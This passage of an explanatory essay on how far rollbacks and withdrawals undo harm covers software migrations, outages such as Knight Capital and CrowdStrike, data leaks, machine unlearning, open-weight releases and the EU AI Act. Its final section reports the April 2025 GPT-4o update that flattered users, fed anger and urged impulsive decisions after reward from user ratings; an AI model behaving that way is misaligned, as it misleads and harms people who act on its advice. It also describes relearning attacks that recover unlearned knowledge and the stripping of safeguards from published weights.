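The store can fully prevent an outside effect only while it is still holding the message back. Once the final rejection has gone out, the replay deliberately doesn't deliver the original message, even though the repaired system could. The sender may have sent it again or phoned instead, which the store cannot detect. A sender who did neither is left with a mistaken rejection notice. Brown and Patterson describe no correction for that person, and the apologies go only to the store's own users.

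An apology explains the change to those users but does not undo what they learned or did before it. If a wrong setting delivers a letter about one employee's salary to a colleague, the replay puts the letter in the right mailbox and leaves a note in the wrong one, but the colleague still knows the salary. Brown and Patterson expected people to accept such changes if the explanation was good enough, and pointed out that virus filters were already replacing suspicious messages with notices. That is fair evidence that users tolerate a missing message, but little evidence of how they react when they have already relied on one.

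Once a user has replied to a garbled order, the reply is on somebody else's server, where the e-mail store can neither undo anything nor leave a note. Brown and Patterson wrote that, "unlike some brave researchers", they did not intend to tackle "unsending e-mail on the Internet".

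## Software releases, 2003 to 2024: data migrations, completed trades and crashed machines

Brown and Patterson's store could replay a day's mail on different software because it kept each request in a form that both versions accepted. Most software keeps only the results of requests, so after a rollback the old version has to work with data the new one wrote, which it may misread or fail to read.

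### Why old code fails on new data

A program saves a record as a row of bytes, and the program that later loads it has to interpret those bytes by the same rules. A new version can change the rules in ways that look harmless. *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in HDFS, a system that spreads files over many machines. HDFS recorded each storage type as a number, its position in a list. When developers added a new type in the middle of the list, the number of every later type went up by one.

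Suppose such a list contains disk, flash and tape, in that order, and developers insert memory after flash. The new version then writes 3 for memory and 4 for tape. After a rollback, the old version stops with an error when it loads a 4, because its list has only three entries. Loading a 3 is worse, because the old version treats the file as stored on tape and reports no error that would alert anyone.

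Versions can also be incompatible when no stored data is involved. In an AWS example, two servers signal to each other every five seconds and close the connection if no signal arrives in time. An engineer changes the interval to ten seconds. Operators of large services upgrade a few servers at a time, so a server on the new version signals too rarely to one still on the old version, which closes the connection. A gradual rollback puts the same mix of versions back into service.

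### Renaming a database column in six steps

Suppose engineers want to rename a column in a shop's customer table from surname to family_name. The database can do this with one command, but every server still running the old code then gets an error when it looks for surname. The engineers can't switch the code and the column together, because servers take up a new version at different times. If they later roll back the code, the old version produces the same error on every server.

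The usual solution is to keep both columns for a while. Engineers call it expand and contract, because the table first grows to hold both columns and then shrinks again:

1. The engineers add an empty column, family_name. Version 1 of the code, which is still running, ignores it.
2. They release version 2, which reads surname but writes every new or changed name to both columns.
3. When every server runs version 2, a program copies the existing surnames into family_name.
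4. They release version 3, which reads family_name and still writes to both columns.
5. They release version 4, which reads and writes only family_name.
6. They delete the surname column.

| After step | Code reads | Code writes | Oldest version that can return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | surname | surname | 1 |
| 2 | surname | both | 1 |
| 3 | surname | both | 1 |
| 4 | family_name | both | 1 |
| 5 | family_name | family_name | 3 |
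| 6 | family_name | family_name | 4 |

The engineers can safely return to version 1 up to the end of step 4, because until then the surname column holds every customer's current name. Once any server runs version 4, customers who sign up through it have nothing in that column, and customers who change their name through it still have their old one there. The engineers can then go back only as far as version 3. After step 6 they can't return to version 3 either, because it writes to a column that no longer exists.

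Even before that point, the engineers need to roll back with care. If they go straight from version 3 to version 1, some servers will update only surname for a few minutes while others still read family_name, so a customer may see an outdated name. Going through version 2 avoids this. The engineers must also repeat the copying before trying version 3 again, because version 1 wrote nothing to the new column.

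The engineers can recover from a missed deadline here because renaming a column loses no data. A program can copy family_name back into surname, and they can then restore version 1. But if they merge first names and surnames into one column and delete the old columns, no program can reliably split "Anna Maria Lopez" again. Only a backup has the correct split, and it lacks everyone who joined after it was made.

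### Reading a format before writing it

Keeping two copies of everything can be expensive, and AWS describes a cheaper method called two-phase deployment. In its example, engineers want to change the text format in which a service stores its data from XML to JSON. If they made the change in one release, the upgraded servers would write JSON that the remaining servers couldn't read. They therefore first release a version that can read JSON.

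In the "Prepare" phase, the engineers release a version that reads both formats and still writes XML. They can roll this back freely, because no JSON exists yet. In the "Activate" phase, they release a version that writes JSON. They can roll this back too, but only to the Prepare version, which can read the JSON already written.

Operators can safely roll back to the original version, which reads only XML, until the first server starts writing JSON. The column example allows rollback for longer, because writing both copies keeps version 1 usable even after the new column is in use. To compensate, Amazon waits, usually for a few days, between the two phases. If a fault takes longer than that to appear, it is too late to return safely to the original version.

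The method also depends on every server having completed the Prepare phase. Many release tools report success once a minimum number of machines are healthy, and a server that missed the update will fail when it first reads a JSON file. The engineer who wrote AWS's guidance once coordinated a similar change across the servers of DynamoDB, Amazon's database service, and checked every server at the end of each phase. The software must also be able to read XML until a program has rewritten every old file, which may take much longer than the release.

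Adding a field to a record may not need two phases if the old version keeps fields it doesn't recognise when it saves a record, because the new data then survives a rollback. If the old version discards those fields, each save after a rollback deletes the new data. For example, when a customer edits an address, the old version saves the record without the new field, and returning to the new version doesn't restore the lost data.

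Amazon tests whether a release can be rolled back safely by upgrading half the servers in a test environment, then all of them, and then rolling back, with realistic traffic throughout. A faulty change once passed because the test environment had only one server per service, so the old and new versions never ran at the same time. Amazon's engineers learned from this to run both versions side by side during the tests.

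### What 123 failed upgrades had in common

Zhang and colleagues studied 123 upgrade failures in eight open-source systems that store or process data on many machines, including HDFS and the Cassandra database. They searched the systems' public bug reports for the word "upgrade" and excluded faults that would also occur in a fresh installation of the new version.

In 77 of the 123 cases, or 63%, the two versions made incompatible assumptions about data they shared. About 60% of those 77 involved persistent data, and the rest involved messages between machines. Most of the other failures happened when the upgrade procedure interfered with normal operation. Twenty of the 123 failures caused data loss or corruption.

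Two of the cases show why it matters which version wrote the incompatible data. In Mesos, a system for sharing machines between programs, the new version required an ID in each saved checkpoint, but the old version had never written one, so the upgrade brought down every worker machine. The old version could presumably still have read its own checkpoints, so rolling back was a plausible remedy. In HDFS, the new version loaded an old checkpoint without filling in an index of the files, and later saved a new checkpoint that lacked the index. When it next loaded its own checkpoint, all the files were gone. An operator who rolled back at that point would have needed a copy of the older checkpoint.

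Two-phase deployment requires developers to write code that reads two formats, and this code is a common source of faults. In 24 of the failures, the code for reading the other version's format was wrong. Another 17 happened because nobody had written any.

Many of these failures were easy to reproduce. More than 80% appeared between consecutive versions, and none needed more than three machines to reproduce. Even so, 70 of the 112 whose timing was clear reached a public release. Only four of the eight systems had any upgrade tests, and those were limited. *UpFuzz* (Han, P C and colleagues, 2026) later described a tool that generates such tests. The tool found 15 unknown data-format faults in the latest stable versions of Cassandra, HDFS and HBase, four of which lose or corrupt data. The developers had confirmed eight of the 15 when the paper appeared.

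The 2021 sample is better evidence of what goes wrong in upgrades than of how often rollback fails. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, operators who solved a problem by returning to the old version may never have reported it, so the sample probably underrepresents faults that rollback fixed. Upgrade failures are rare, making up only 7 of the 198 failures in an earlier random sample from similar systems. But 67% of the 123 upgrade failures in the 2021 sample affected all or most users, compared with 24% of failures in general.

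### Knight Capital: the rollback that spread the fault

The meaning of data can also change before the data reaches a program. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, lost most of its value this way on August 1, 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, published its findings in *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

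To prepare for a new program at the New York Stock Exchange, Knight's developers wrote code for eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. They reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting in each order, to mark orders for the program. The flag had once activated Power Peg, an old function that Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg originally stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares, but in 2005 Knight moved the code that kept count and didn't retest the function.

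A technician installed the new code on seven of the servers and missed the eighth, and nobody checked. Knight had spread the installation over several days, but this didn't expose the mistake because the exchange's program didn't start until August 1. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

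When the market opened, the seven updated servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which sent orders without stopping. While looking for the cause, Knight's staff rolled back the new code on the seven working servers. The rollback restored the previous version, which also contained Power Peg, and because flagged orders were still arriving, it caused the same fault on those servers.

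Knight could have rolled back safely only if it had also removed the flag from incoming orders. It could have repaired the eighth server by installing the new code there, but only once someone had found the cause. Until then, the safe choice was to disconnect the servers from the market. The SEC criticised Knight for having no clear guidance on when its staff should disconnect them.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. To close these positions, it had to sell the unwanted shares and buy back the others, and it lost more than $460 million.

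Knight couldn't cancel the trades itself, because each involved another party. KCUR's *Sharp Swings In Stocks Renew Concerns About Computer Trading* (2012) reported that the exchange had reviewed trades in 140 stocks and decided to cancel some in only six, where the price was at least 30% above or below the opening price. According to Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital trading malfunction spooks trading on New York Stock Exchange*, the cutoff for cancelling trades in one of the six, Wizard Software, was $4.68, so a sale to Knight at $4.67 stood.

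Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, defended the decision not to cancel all of Knight's trades in Financial Planning's *Schapiro*. She said there was no good reason to spread the losses from Knight's mistake across the market, and that the regulator wouldn't go beyond its rules on clearly erroneous trades. Knight's trades had moved prices, so some other investors had paid too much and others had gained. Cancelling all the trades would have taken money from people who had traded in good faith and might already have spent it.

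Five days later, Knight Capital (2012) raised $400 million to stay in business by issuing shares equal to about 73% of the company. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges (SEC, 2013). Neither sum went to the investors who had traded at distorted prices.

### GitHub: two sets of writes

In October 2018, GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, had to choose between returning quickly to its earlier setup and keeping the data users had just written. The cause was network maintenance, not a software release, but a company faces the same choice when it rolls back a release after users have added data.

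GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) explains that workers replacing optical equipment cut the connection to the company's main data center, on the US East Coast, for 43 seconds. GitHub's automatic failover system then sent new database writes to the West Coast. When the connection returned, each coast's databases held writes that the other lacked. The East had a few seconds of older writes, and the West had newer ones that kept accumulating.

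By the time engineers understood this, the West Coast databases held more than 30 minutes of users' work. Going back to the East Coast databases at once would have discarded that work. Staying with the West Coast kept it but left the site almost unusable for many people, because programs on the East Coast were too slow when every database request had to cross the country. GitHub chose to keep the data, an approach it called "failing-forward".

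The engineers restored the East Coast databases from backups, copied the newer writes into them from the West, and then switched back. This took far longer than expected because the backups ran to several terabytes and were stored with an outside service, and GitHub had never before had to rebuild a whole group of databases from them. At 06:51 the next morning the company estimated two more hours, but the databases weren't fully in sync until 16:24, partly because people in Europe and the US had started work and were adding data. The service was impaired for 24 hours and 11 minutes.

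A few seconds of writes still existed only on the East Coast, including 954 in one of the busiest groups of databases. GitHub extracted these writes from the logs and began sorting those it could merge automatically from those it would have to discuss with users. Some needed no action because users had already noticed the missing work and redone it. GitHub reported that no user data was lost, although it was still sorting the writes.

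During the repair, GitHub also held back notifications to other companies' servers and builds of users' websites. More than 5 million notifications were waiting when it resumed. About 200,000 had passed an internal time limit, and GitHub's system discarded them before anyone noticed and extended the limit. Output commit also relies on holding messages back until the data is safe, but a message held too long may never be sent.

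### TSB: five million customers in one weekend

TSB, a British bank, still depended on the computer systems of its former owner, Lloyds, when the Spanish bank Sabadell bought it in 2015. According to Computer Weekly, TSB expected to save £160 million a year by moving to a version of Sabadell's system. In April 2018, TSB moved its customers' accounts to the new system over a single weekend.

TSB says that it moved its cash machines, card payments, mortgages and mobile app before the main migration. In its final notice, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, nevertheless described the customer transfer as "predominantly a single migration event".

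The data arrived intact, according to Finextra's *TSB fined £48.6 million over operational resilience failures*, but the new system couldn't handle TSB's full customer base. The BBC's *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report* reported that up to 1.9 million people couldn't bank online, some for several weeks. TSB accepted that more thorough tests might have found the faults beforehand.

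Returning to the old system would have been difficult even with a perfect copy of its records. Once a customer made a payment on the new system, their balance on the old one was wrong. TSB would have had to move every changed account back in a second migration, during a crisis. If a bank of that size moves 1% of its customers first, it has to move back at most 50,000 accounts, and everyone else still has a working system.

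TSB repaired the new system instead, and normal service didn't return until December 2018, according to the Bank of England. TSB paid customers £32.7 million in redress. Its regulators also fined it £48.65 million, which would have been £69.5 million without a 30% discount for settling. Mishcon de Reya's *Following a joint investigation, the PRA and FCA have fined TSB Bank* (2023) lists fines of £29.75 million from the Financial Conduct Authority and £18.9 million from the Prudential Regulation Authority. Finextra gives the total cost of remediation and compensation as £366 million.

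Compensation could replace lost money, most of which a bank can calculate from its records. A customer who could not pay a supplier for two weeks may also have lost the supplier, which is harder to prove and to put right.

### CrowdStrike: machines that couldn't receive the repair

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty software update to customers' Windows computers. Han and colleagues attribute the failure to a mismatch in data format and report that 8.5 million systems crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after about 80 minutes, which protected computers that hadn't yet received it.

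The withdrawal did little for computers that had already crashed. Many crashed again each time they started, before they could download a correction, so a technician had to start each one in a restricted mode and delete the faulty file. CrowdStrike had a good copy of the earlier file but could deliver it only to a running computer. At 15 minutes each, 8.5 million repairs would take more than 2 million hours of work.

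CrowdStrike's customers could restore most of these computers exactly by deleting one file, but they couldn't recover the work the computers should have done in the meantime. A canary release would have helped a great deal, because a crash is obvious within minutes. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of those computers and waited an hour, only about 85,000 of them would have crashed.

### Rolling forward or keeping releases reversible

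Some engineers argue that a team should always roll forward. Their best argument is that the old version has never run on today's data, whereas a repaired new version has at least been written for it. Renaming a column reversibly also takes six steps, and the code that reads both formats may have faults of its own. A rollback also removes everything else in the release, including any security fix, which may reopen a hole that attackers now know about.

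The argument for keeping every release reversible is that engineers can roll back before they understand the fault. A hurried repair can make things worse, as Hilton warned from experience at Google. Zhang and colleagues give the example of February 29, 2012, when a leap-day bug brought down Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Developers sent out an upgrade to fix it, but the upgrade was incompatible with a network component, and Azure was down for another three hours.

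Only a few releases need extra work to make them reversible, too. Suppose a team ships 200 releases a year and ten of them change how the software stores data. The other 190 are usually easy to reverse. The team has to split only the ten, which AWS says is typically possible. Always rolling forward would save the team the work on those ten, but it would give up a quick remedy for the other 190.

Rolling back is therefore the better default while the old version can read everything the new one has written. Rolling forward is better once going back would discard users' work, as at GitHub, or once engineers have deleted something the old version needs. It can also be better when a fault affects only one location, in which case AWS suggests waiting for a release that contains the fix.

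Neither choice is safe when nobody knows whether the old version works under current conditions and the fault is causing harm outside the company every second. Knight's staff needed to stop the servers before deciding which version to run. Knight would have lost some business for an hour or so as customers sent their orders elsewhere, but each minute of delay was costing about $10 million.

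## Leaked data and published model weights, 2023 to 2026

CrowdStrike's customers helped remove the faulty file because they wanted it gone. After a leak, people with copies may want to keep them, and the operator often doesn't know who those people are.

### Why nobody can undo a disclosure

A company that leaks its customer list can't exactly restore the earlier situation, because strangers now have the list too. Returning a stolen bicycle leaves the thief without it, but someone who returns leaked data can keep a copy. The company can ask recipients to delete their copies, and honest ones may agree, but it can't check whether they made other copies first. It also can't make people forget what they have read, such as someone's diagnosis in leaked medical records.

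An operator can sometimes make leaked information worthless. A stolen password is dangerous only because a server accepts it, and the same is true of an API key, a secret code that gives a program access to an online service. Once the operator issues a new key and cancels the old one, the stolen copy no longer works.

Replacing a leaked key protects only the data a thief hasn't yet copied. Suppose a key leaks at 9:00, a thief uses it to copy 100 customer records per second, and the company cancels it at 9:20. The thief still has 120,000 records. If engineers later roll back to a release that contains the old key, the program stops working, and somebody in a hurry may reactivate the key and reopen the leak.

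Other kinds of data are harder to replace. A bank can issue a new card number within days, but a person can change a leaked home address only by moving, and nobody can replace a medical history, a fingerprint or a confession. When such data leaks, the company can only limit the spread and tell the people concerned. A warning helps someone whose address has leaked to distrust a letter that quotes it, but it does much less for someone whose employer has already read about his illness.

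### The ChatGPT bug of March 2023

In March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of strangers' conversations in their own chat history. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces the fault to open-source software that connected the company's servers to a cache, a fast store of copied user information.

The servers shared a pool of connections to the cache. On each connection, a server put a request in one queue and took the reply from another. If it cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply stayed in the queue, and the next request on that connection received it. If Ana's request for her account details was cancelled at that point, Ben could ask for his own and get Ana's. Usually the leftover reply was the wrong type of data and only caused an error. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on March 20, OpenAI made a server change that caused a spike in cancellations,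 so mismatches became more common.

The bug may also have shown some people the first message of a stranger's new conversation. It may have exposed payment details for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. Other users could have seen a subscriber's name, email address, payment address, card type, card expiry date and the last four digits of the card number, but not the full number. Some of this information appeared on an account page, and some subscription emails containing the card type and last four digits went to the wrong people. OpenAI believed that strangers actually saw the data of extremely few people.

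OpenAI took ChatGPT offline, fixed the bug, and restored the service and all but a few hours of chat history. It added a check that cached data belongs to the user requesting it, compared several sets of records to identify the affected subscribers, and told them that their payment information may have been exposed. Reversing the server change alone would have been a weaker remedy, because the bug was in the connecting software and OpenAI thought a few emails might have gone to the wrong people before March 20.

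OpenAI also said it was confident there was no ongoing risk to users' data. That is reasonable for the bug, but the misdirected emails may still be in strangers' inboxes. A subscriber could make the four digits useless by getting a new card, but the name and address would stay accurate.

### Shared chats in search results

Users can share a ChatGPT conversation by creating a link to it. In 2025, a checkbox also let them make the shared chat visible to search engines, and some ticked it without realising what it did. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had indexed over 4,500 of these chats, some of them highly personal. According to 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*, a researcher collected a much larger set that included confidential contracts and conversations about people's relationships.

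OpenAI removed the option at the start of August. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, said that it gave people too many opportunities to share things by accident (quoted in Willison, *The ChatGPT sharing dialog*, 2025). OpenAI also worked to remove chats that were already public from search results, and nearly 50,000 disappeared from Google's index, according to Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025).

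Digital Digging, an investigative newsletter, then found 110,000 shared chats in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. In one, a user in an Arabic-speaking country had asked for a story attacking the president, and details in the chat could identify the user. Mark Graham, the archive's director, said that OpenAI had not asked the archive to exclude the chats and that it would probably agree if asked. Hakan later noted in *Fetching websites from the Wayback Machine* that the chats no longer seemed accessible there. By then the Washington Post had published an analysis of 47,000 shared conversations.

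For *ShareChat* (2025), researchers also searched the Wayback Machine for shared links from five chatbots, saved the conversations, and released them as a dataset after removing personal information. The dataset includes chats whose links Google never indexed. Another team downloaded it on August 1, 2026 for *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), when it held 129,584 conversations, 94,086 of them from ChatGPT. Deleting the original link now does not affect any of these copies.

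The damage depends on what a chat contained. Growtika (2025), a marketing agency, listed API keys and confessions with real names among the exposed material. The owner of a key can replace it the same day, but a person whose confession is public can't make it private again. Neither can a former partner named in it, who may never have used ChatGPT and whom OpenAI would have no easy way to notify.

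### When data becomes part of a model

Public text can also end up in the training data of a large language model, the kind of AI model that runs ChatGPT. Training processes the text in batches and adjusts the model's weights slightly after each one. The company can later delete a text from its files, but that does not undo the adjustments.

A database can undo a change because its log holds the old value. A log of training steps wouldn't be enough to remove one text's effect from a model, because each adjustment depends on all the earlier ones. For example, a model might have a single weight that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each number in its training data. Text A contains the number 10 and moves the weight to 5. Text B contains the number 4 and then moves it to 4.5. If the company subtracts the 5 that A added, the weight is −0.5, but a model trained only on B would have a weight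 of 2. To get that value, the company has to go back to the state before A and train again on B.

Returning to older weights removes a text's influence completely, but only if their training data was collected before the text became public. Suppose a company trains one model on data collected up to June 2025 and a second on data up to June 2026. If someone's chat became public in September 2025, going back to the first model removes its influence, along with everything else the second model learned from the newer data. If the chat became public in March 2025, both models may have been trained on it, so the company may have no clean version to return to.

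The remaining exact method is to train a new model from scratch without the text. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so no company will retrain one for every deletion request.

### What unlearning removes

Machine unlearning modifies a finished model to try to match one retrained without a given text, with less computation than retraining. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, defines unlearning as exact if the models it produces have the same probability distribution as models retrained without the text. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, for example in the order of the texts, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different weights. Approximate unlearning allows a gap between the distributions, limited by two small numbers, ε and δ. For any set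 of possible models, the chance that unlearning produces one of them can be at most e^ε times the chance that retraining does, plus δ, and the same must hold with unlearning and retraining swapped. If both numbers are zero, unlearning is exact.

Exact unlearning is computationally infeasible for large language models, according to the survey, so developers use approximate methods. Most of these train the model further so that it stops producing the unwanted information while keeping its other abilities. It is difficult to tell whether the model has lost the information or has only stopped repeating it.

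TOFU, a common test of unlearning, uses biographies of invented authors. Since these people don't exist, a model can't have learned about them anywhere else, so researchers can compare an unlearned model with one that never saw the biographies. Researchers have generally assumed that a good score on such tests means the knowledge can't be recovered. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) challenges that assumption with adversarial tests, in which researchers try to get the information back.

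Another way to check is to train the model a little more and see whether the knowledge returns. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) took models that had unlearned a collection of news articles and trained them for 75 more steps on a small part of it. The information quickly came back, though some of that could be new learning from the articles used in those steps.

A stronger result avoids this problem. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack that defeated leading unlearning methods by training the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Those examples didn't contain the knowledge the model was meant to unlearn, so that knowledge must still have been in the weights.

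Unlearning methods are improving. The numbers a model uses internally to represent a text vary a great deal along a few main directions and only slightly along many minor ones. Existing methods mostly alter the main directions, and further training easily reverses that. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) altered the minor directions instead and found much better resistance to further training on three datasets. But surviving the attacks that its inventors tried doesn't show that a method has removed the information.

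Hiding information can be enough when the developer runs the model on its own servers, because most outsiders can only type questions. The developer can also block some questions and answers with separate filters. Neither protection is reliable once outsiders have the weights, because they can train the model further themselves.

Leaving the data out from the start is safer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removing harmful examples before training can prevent misuse through later retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though it may also weaken useful abilities. Tse and colleagues cite studies that found no loss of performance on unrelated tasks. Both sources describe filtering as an incomplete defence. A model that never learned a dangerous procedure can still help someone who pastes it into the conversation.

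### Publishing a model's weights

A developer can also publish a model's weights on purpose, making it an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. Tse and colleagues, from the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, write that such releases are "one-directional", because a developer can open a closed model later but can't close an open one. Concordia AI had written an earlier framework with another laboratory, and many of its procedures assumed that a developer could restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release. The new framework by Tse and colleagues replaces procedures that no longer work once the weights are public.

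The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concludes that a "wholesale rollback" of published weights is impossible. Model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face can remove a model, which stops many casual users, but a determined person can still use a copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere.

Rolling forward to a repaired version doesn't work reliably either. When a developer repairs a model on its own servers, every user gets the fix, but once the weights are published, each person decides whether to install it. Someone who wants the model for a harmful purpose has good reason to keep the old one. They don't need much skill, because an expert team can remove the safeguards once and post the altered model for others to download. For now, the danger from the largest models comes mostly from well-funded groups, because those models are expensive to run.

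Developers have to test model weights before publishing them because nobody can recall them afterward. When OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it reported that it had retrained versions of them for harmful purposes and that these did not reach its threshold for high capability. This test is sensible because it measures what a hostile user could make of the model, but it can cover only the methods available at the time. Someone with a better method in 2027 can still apply it to the same weights.

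Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, citing its potential for harmful as well as useful work. Selected security partners first tested it in controlled settings, then more people got access through Z.AI's servers, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The earlier stages worked like a canary release, since Z.AI could have ended access at any point. Publishing weights can't be staged this way, because one person in a test group of 1% could repost the file for everyone.

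Theft can also make weights available without any of these precautions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025.

### How much a new release adds

Supporters of open weights reply that irreversibility matters only if a release adds danger beyond what existing models already pose, which is called marginal risk. If people can already get the same abilities cheaply from other models, publishing one more changes little. The benefits can also be large. Researchers can examine the model, hospitals can run it without sending patients' data to another company, and security teams can adapt it to their own systems.

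The argument is convincing for a model clearly weaker than ones already public. It is less convincing when the comparison is with a closed model, because a closed model's developer can still block a user or switch the model off. Publishing the weights removes those options even if the two models are equally capable.

For the most capable models, much of the added risk from publishing weights is that abilities become available without safeguards sooner. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyber tasks, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). AISI describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare before the same abilities are available without safeguards. If another developer would have published an equally capable model four months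 later, an early release gives defenders four fewer months to prepare. But if every developer decides that publishing does little harm because another would publish anyway, one of them will publish.

Small increases in risk also accumulate. If each of twelve releases raises the risk by 5% over the one before, the total rises by about 80%, although no single release looks alarming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* and Tse and colleagues both warn about this. A developer that accepts the marginal-risk argument for one release should therefore also compare the model with what was public a year or two earlier. Tse and colleagues advise developers to review the running total periodically and to set stricter limits on dangerous abilities for open models than for closed ones. If a model turns out to be too dangerous after publication, they say, the response has to come from everyone else,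 such as the sites that host it.

### Withdrawal and recall in the EU AI Act

Article 3 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines two ways of taking back an AI system. A withdrawal is any measure that aims to stop a system in the supply chain from becoming available on the market. A recall applies to a system that deployers (the organisations and professionals who use it in their work) already have, and is any measure that aims to return the system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use.

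The effect of a recall depends on where the system runs. The provider can switch off a system on its own servers for everyone within minutes, but it needs a hospital's cooperation to recall a copy installed on the hospital's computers. The definition covers measures that "aim" at these results, so asking deployers to delete their copies could count as a recall even if some ignore the request. Returning a copy also achieves less than returning a faulty car, since the deployer can send the file back and still have it.

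The Act's definition of a recall doesn't cover people who downloaded the weights for private use, because its definition of deployers excludes personal, non-professional users. A withdrawal could remove the model from a download site, but copies already on people's computers would keep working. Tse and colleagues describe early research on encrypted weights that run only after authorised decryption. A provider could disable a copy of such weights by refusing authorisation, but nobody has yet demonstrated this on the most capable models.

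Neither measure undoes what a system has already done, such as revealing patients' records to strangers or giving wrong answers that people still rely on. Other laws may require the company to notify or compensate the patients.

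## What users believe after a model is withdrawn, 2025 to 2026

A developer can withdraw a chat model that runs only on its own servers, but users keep any beliefs they got from it.

### The over-agreeable GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) calls the new version sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please people by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

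By Sunday the problem was clear to OpenAI's staff. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. Some users had the faulty version for up to five days.

OpenAI trains its chat models by rewarding answers that score well on several measures. For this update it added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI's early assessment was that this measure and some other changes had weakened the main one, which had limited flattery.

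The same preference helped hide the fault before release. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, much as in a canary release, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. The fault led to approval rather than errors or complaints, so the update would probably also have passed a larger or longer trial with the same measurements.

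### People who had already acted

Suppose a user asked ChatGPT on Saturday whether to leave a secure job and put her savings into a café, the model called the plan brilliant, and she resigned on Monday morning. Tuesday's rollback gave her more balanced answers from then on, but it didn't give her the job back. OpenAI also couldn't restore her earlier opinion of the plan, because it had no copy of it.

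OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If the update changed a decision for only one in 100,000 of them, that would be 5,000 people. The real number is hard to estimate, partly because the older version could cause similar harm. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on OpenAI's second account, points to a Rolling Stone article about people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced. It suggests that the update made this pattern much worse but didn't start it, and asks how often it happened.

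Neither of OpenAI's accounts describes any step for people who had already acted on the model's answers. The company promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, to test for sycophancy, to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even subtle changes. These measures protect future users. Anyone who read the two accounts would learn that the model had been too agreeable, but a person who trusted its advice had no particular reason to look for them.

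Some persistent state may also have survived the rollback, because reverting the model doesn't by itself clear ChatGPT's memory of a user. OpenAI had seen cases in which that memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly.

### Taking GPT-4o away

People also adapt to a model, so withdrawing it affects them even when the replacement is better by most measures. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then brought it back after users objected. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 after about two weeks' notice.

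Users objected in August for two main reasons. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and one complained that losing it without notice was a huge blow to their business. Others missed it as they would miss a person. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) classified 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o and found signs of emotional attachment in 402 (27%). One Japanese user, quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), had cried all morning over losing something like a friend. These posts show that the distress existed but not how common it was, since people who didn't mind the change had little reason to write.

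Restoring the old model helped at least some users. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about new models, paraphrases a user who had found the setting for returning to older models and felt that the world was semi-acceptable again. OpenAI could restore the model in August because it still had it and was willing to run it. In February, users couldn't restore it themselves. Developers could still get some versions of GPT-4o directly from OpenAI, but the most recent dated version was from November 2024, and OpenAI hadn't released a fixed copy of the later version that people had been using in ChatGPT.

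It is less clear what users had lost. Many called GPT-4o's successors cold or robotic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which compares the psychological safety of several GPT models, reports no known earlier published study that measured such claims. A developer may have good reason to withdraw a model that people are attached to, and some of what users liked about GPT-4o may have been its agreeableness. More notice, or a few months with both models available, would still let people move their work and adjust.

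### How long a changed belief lasts

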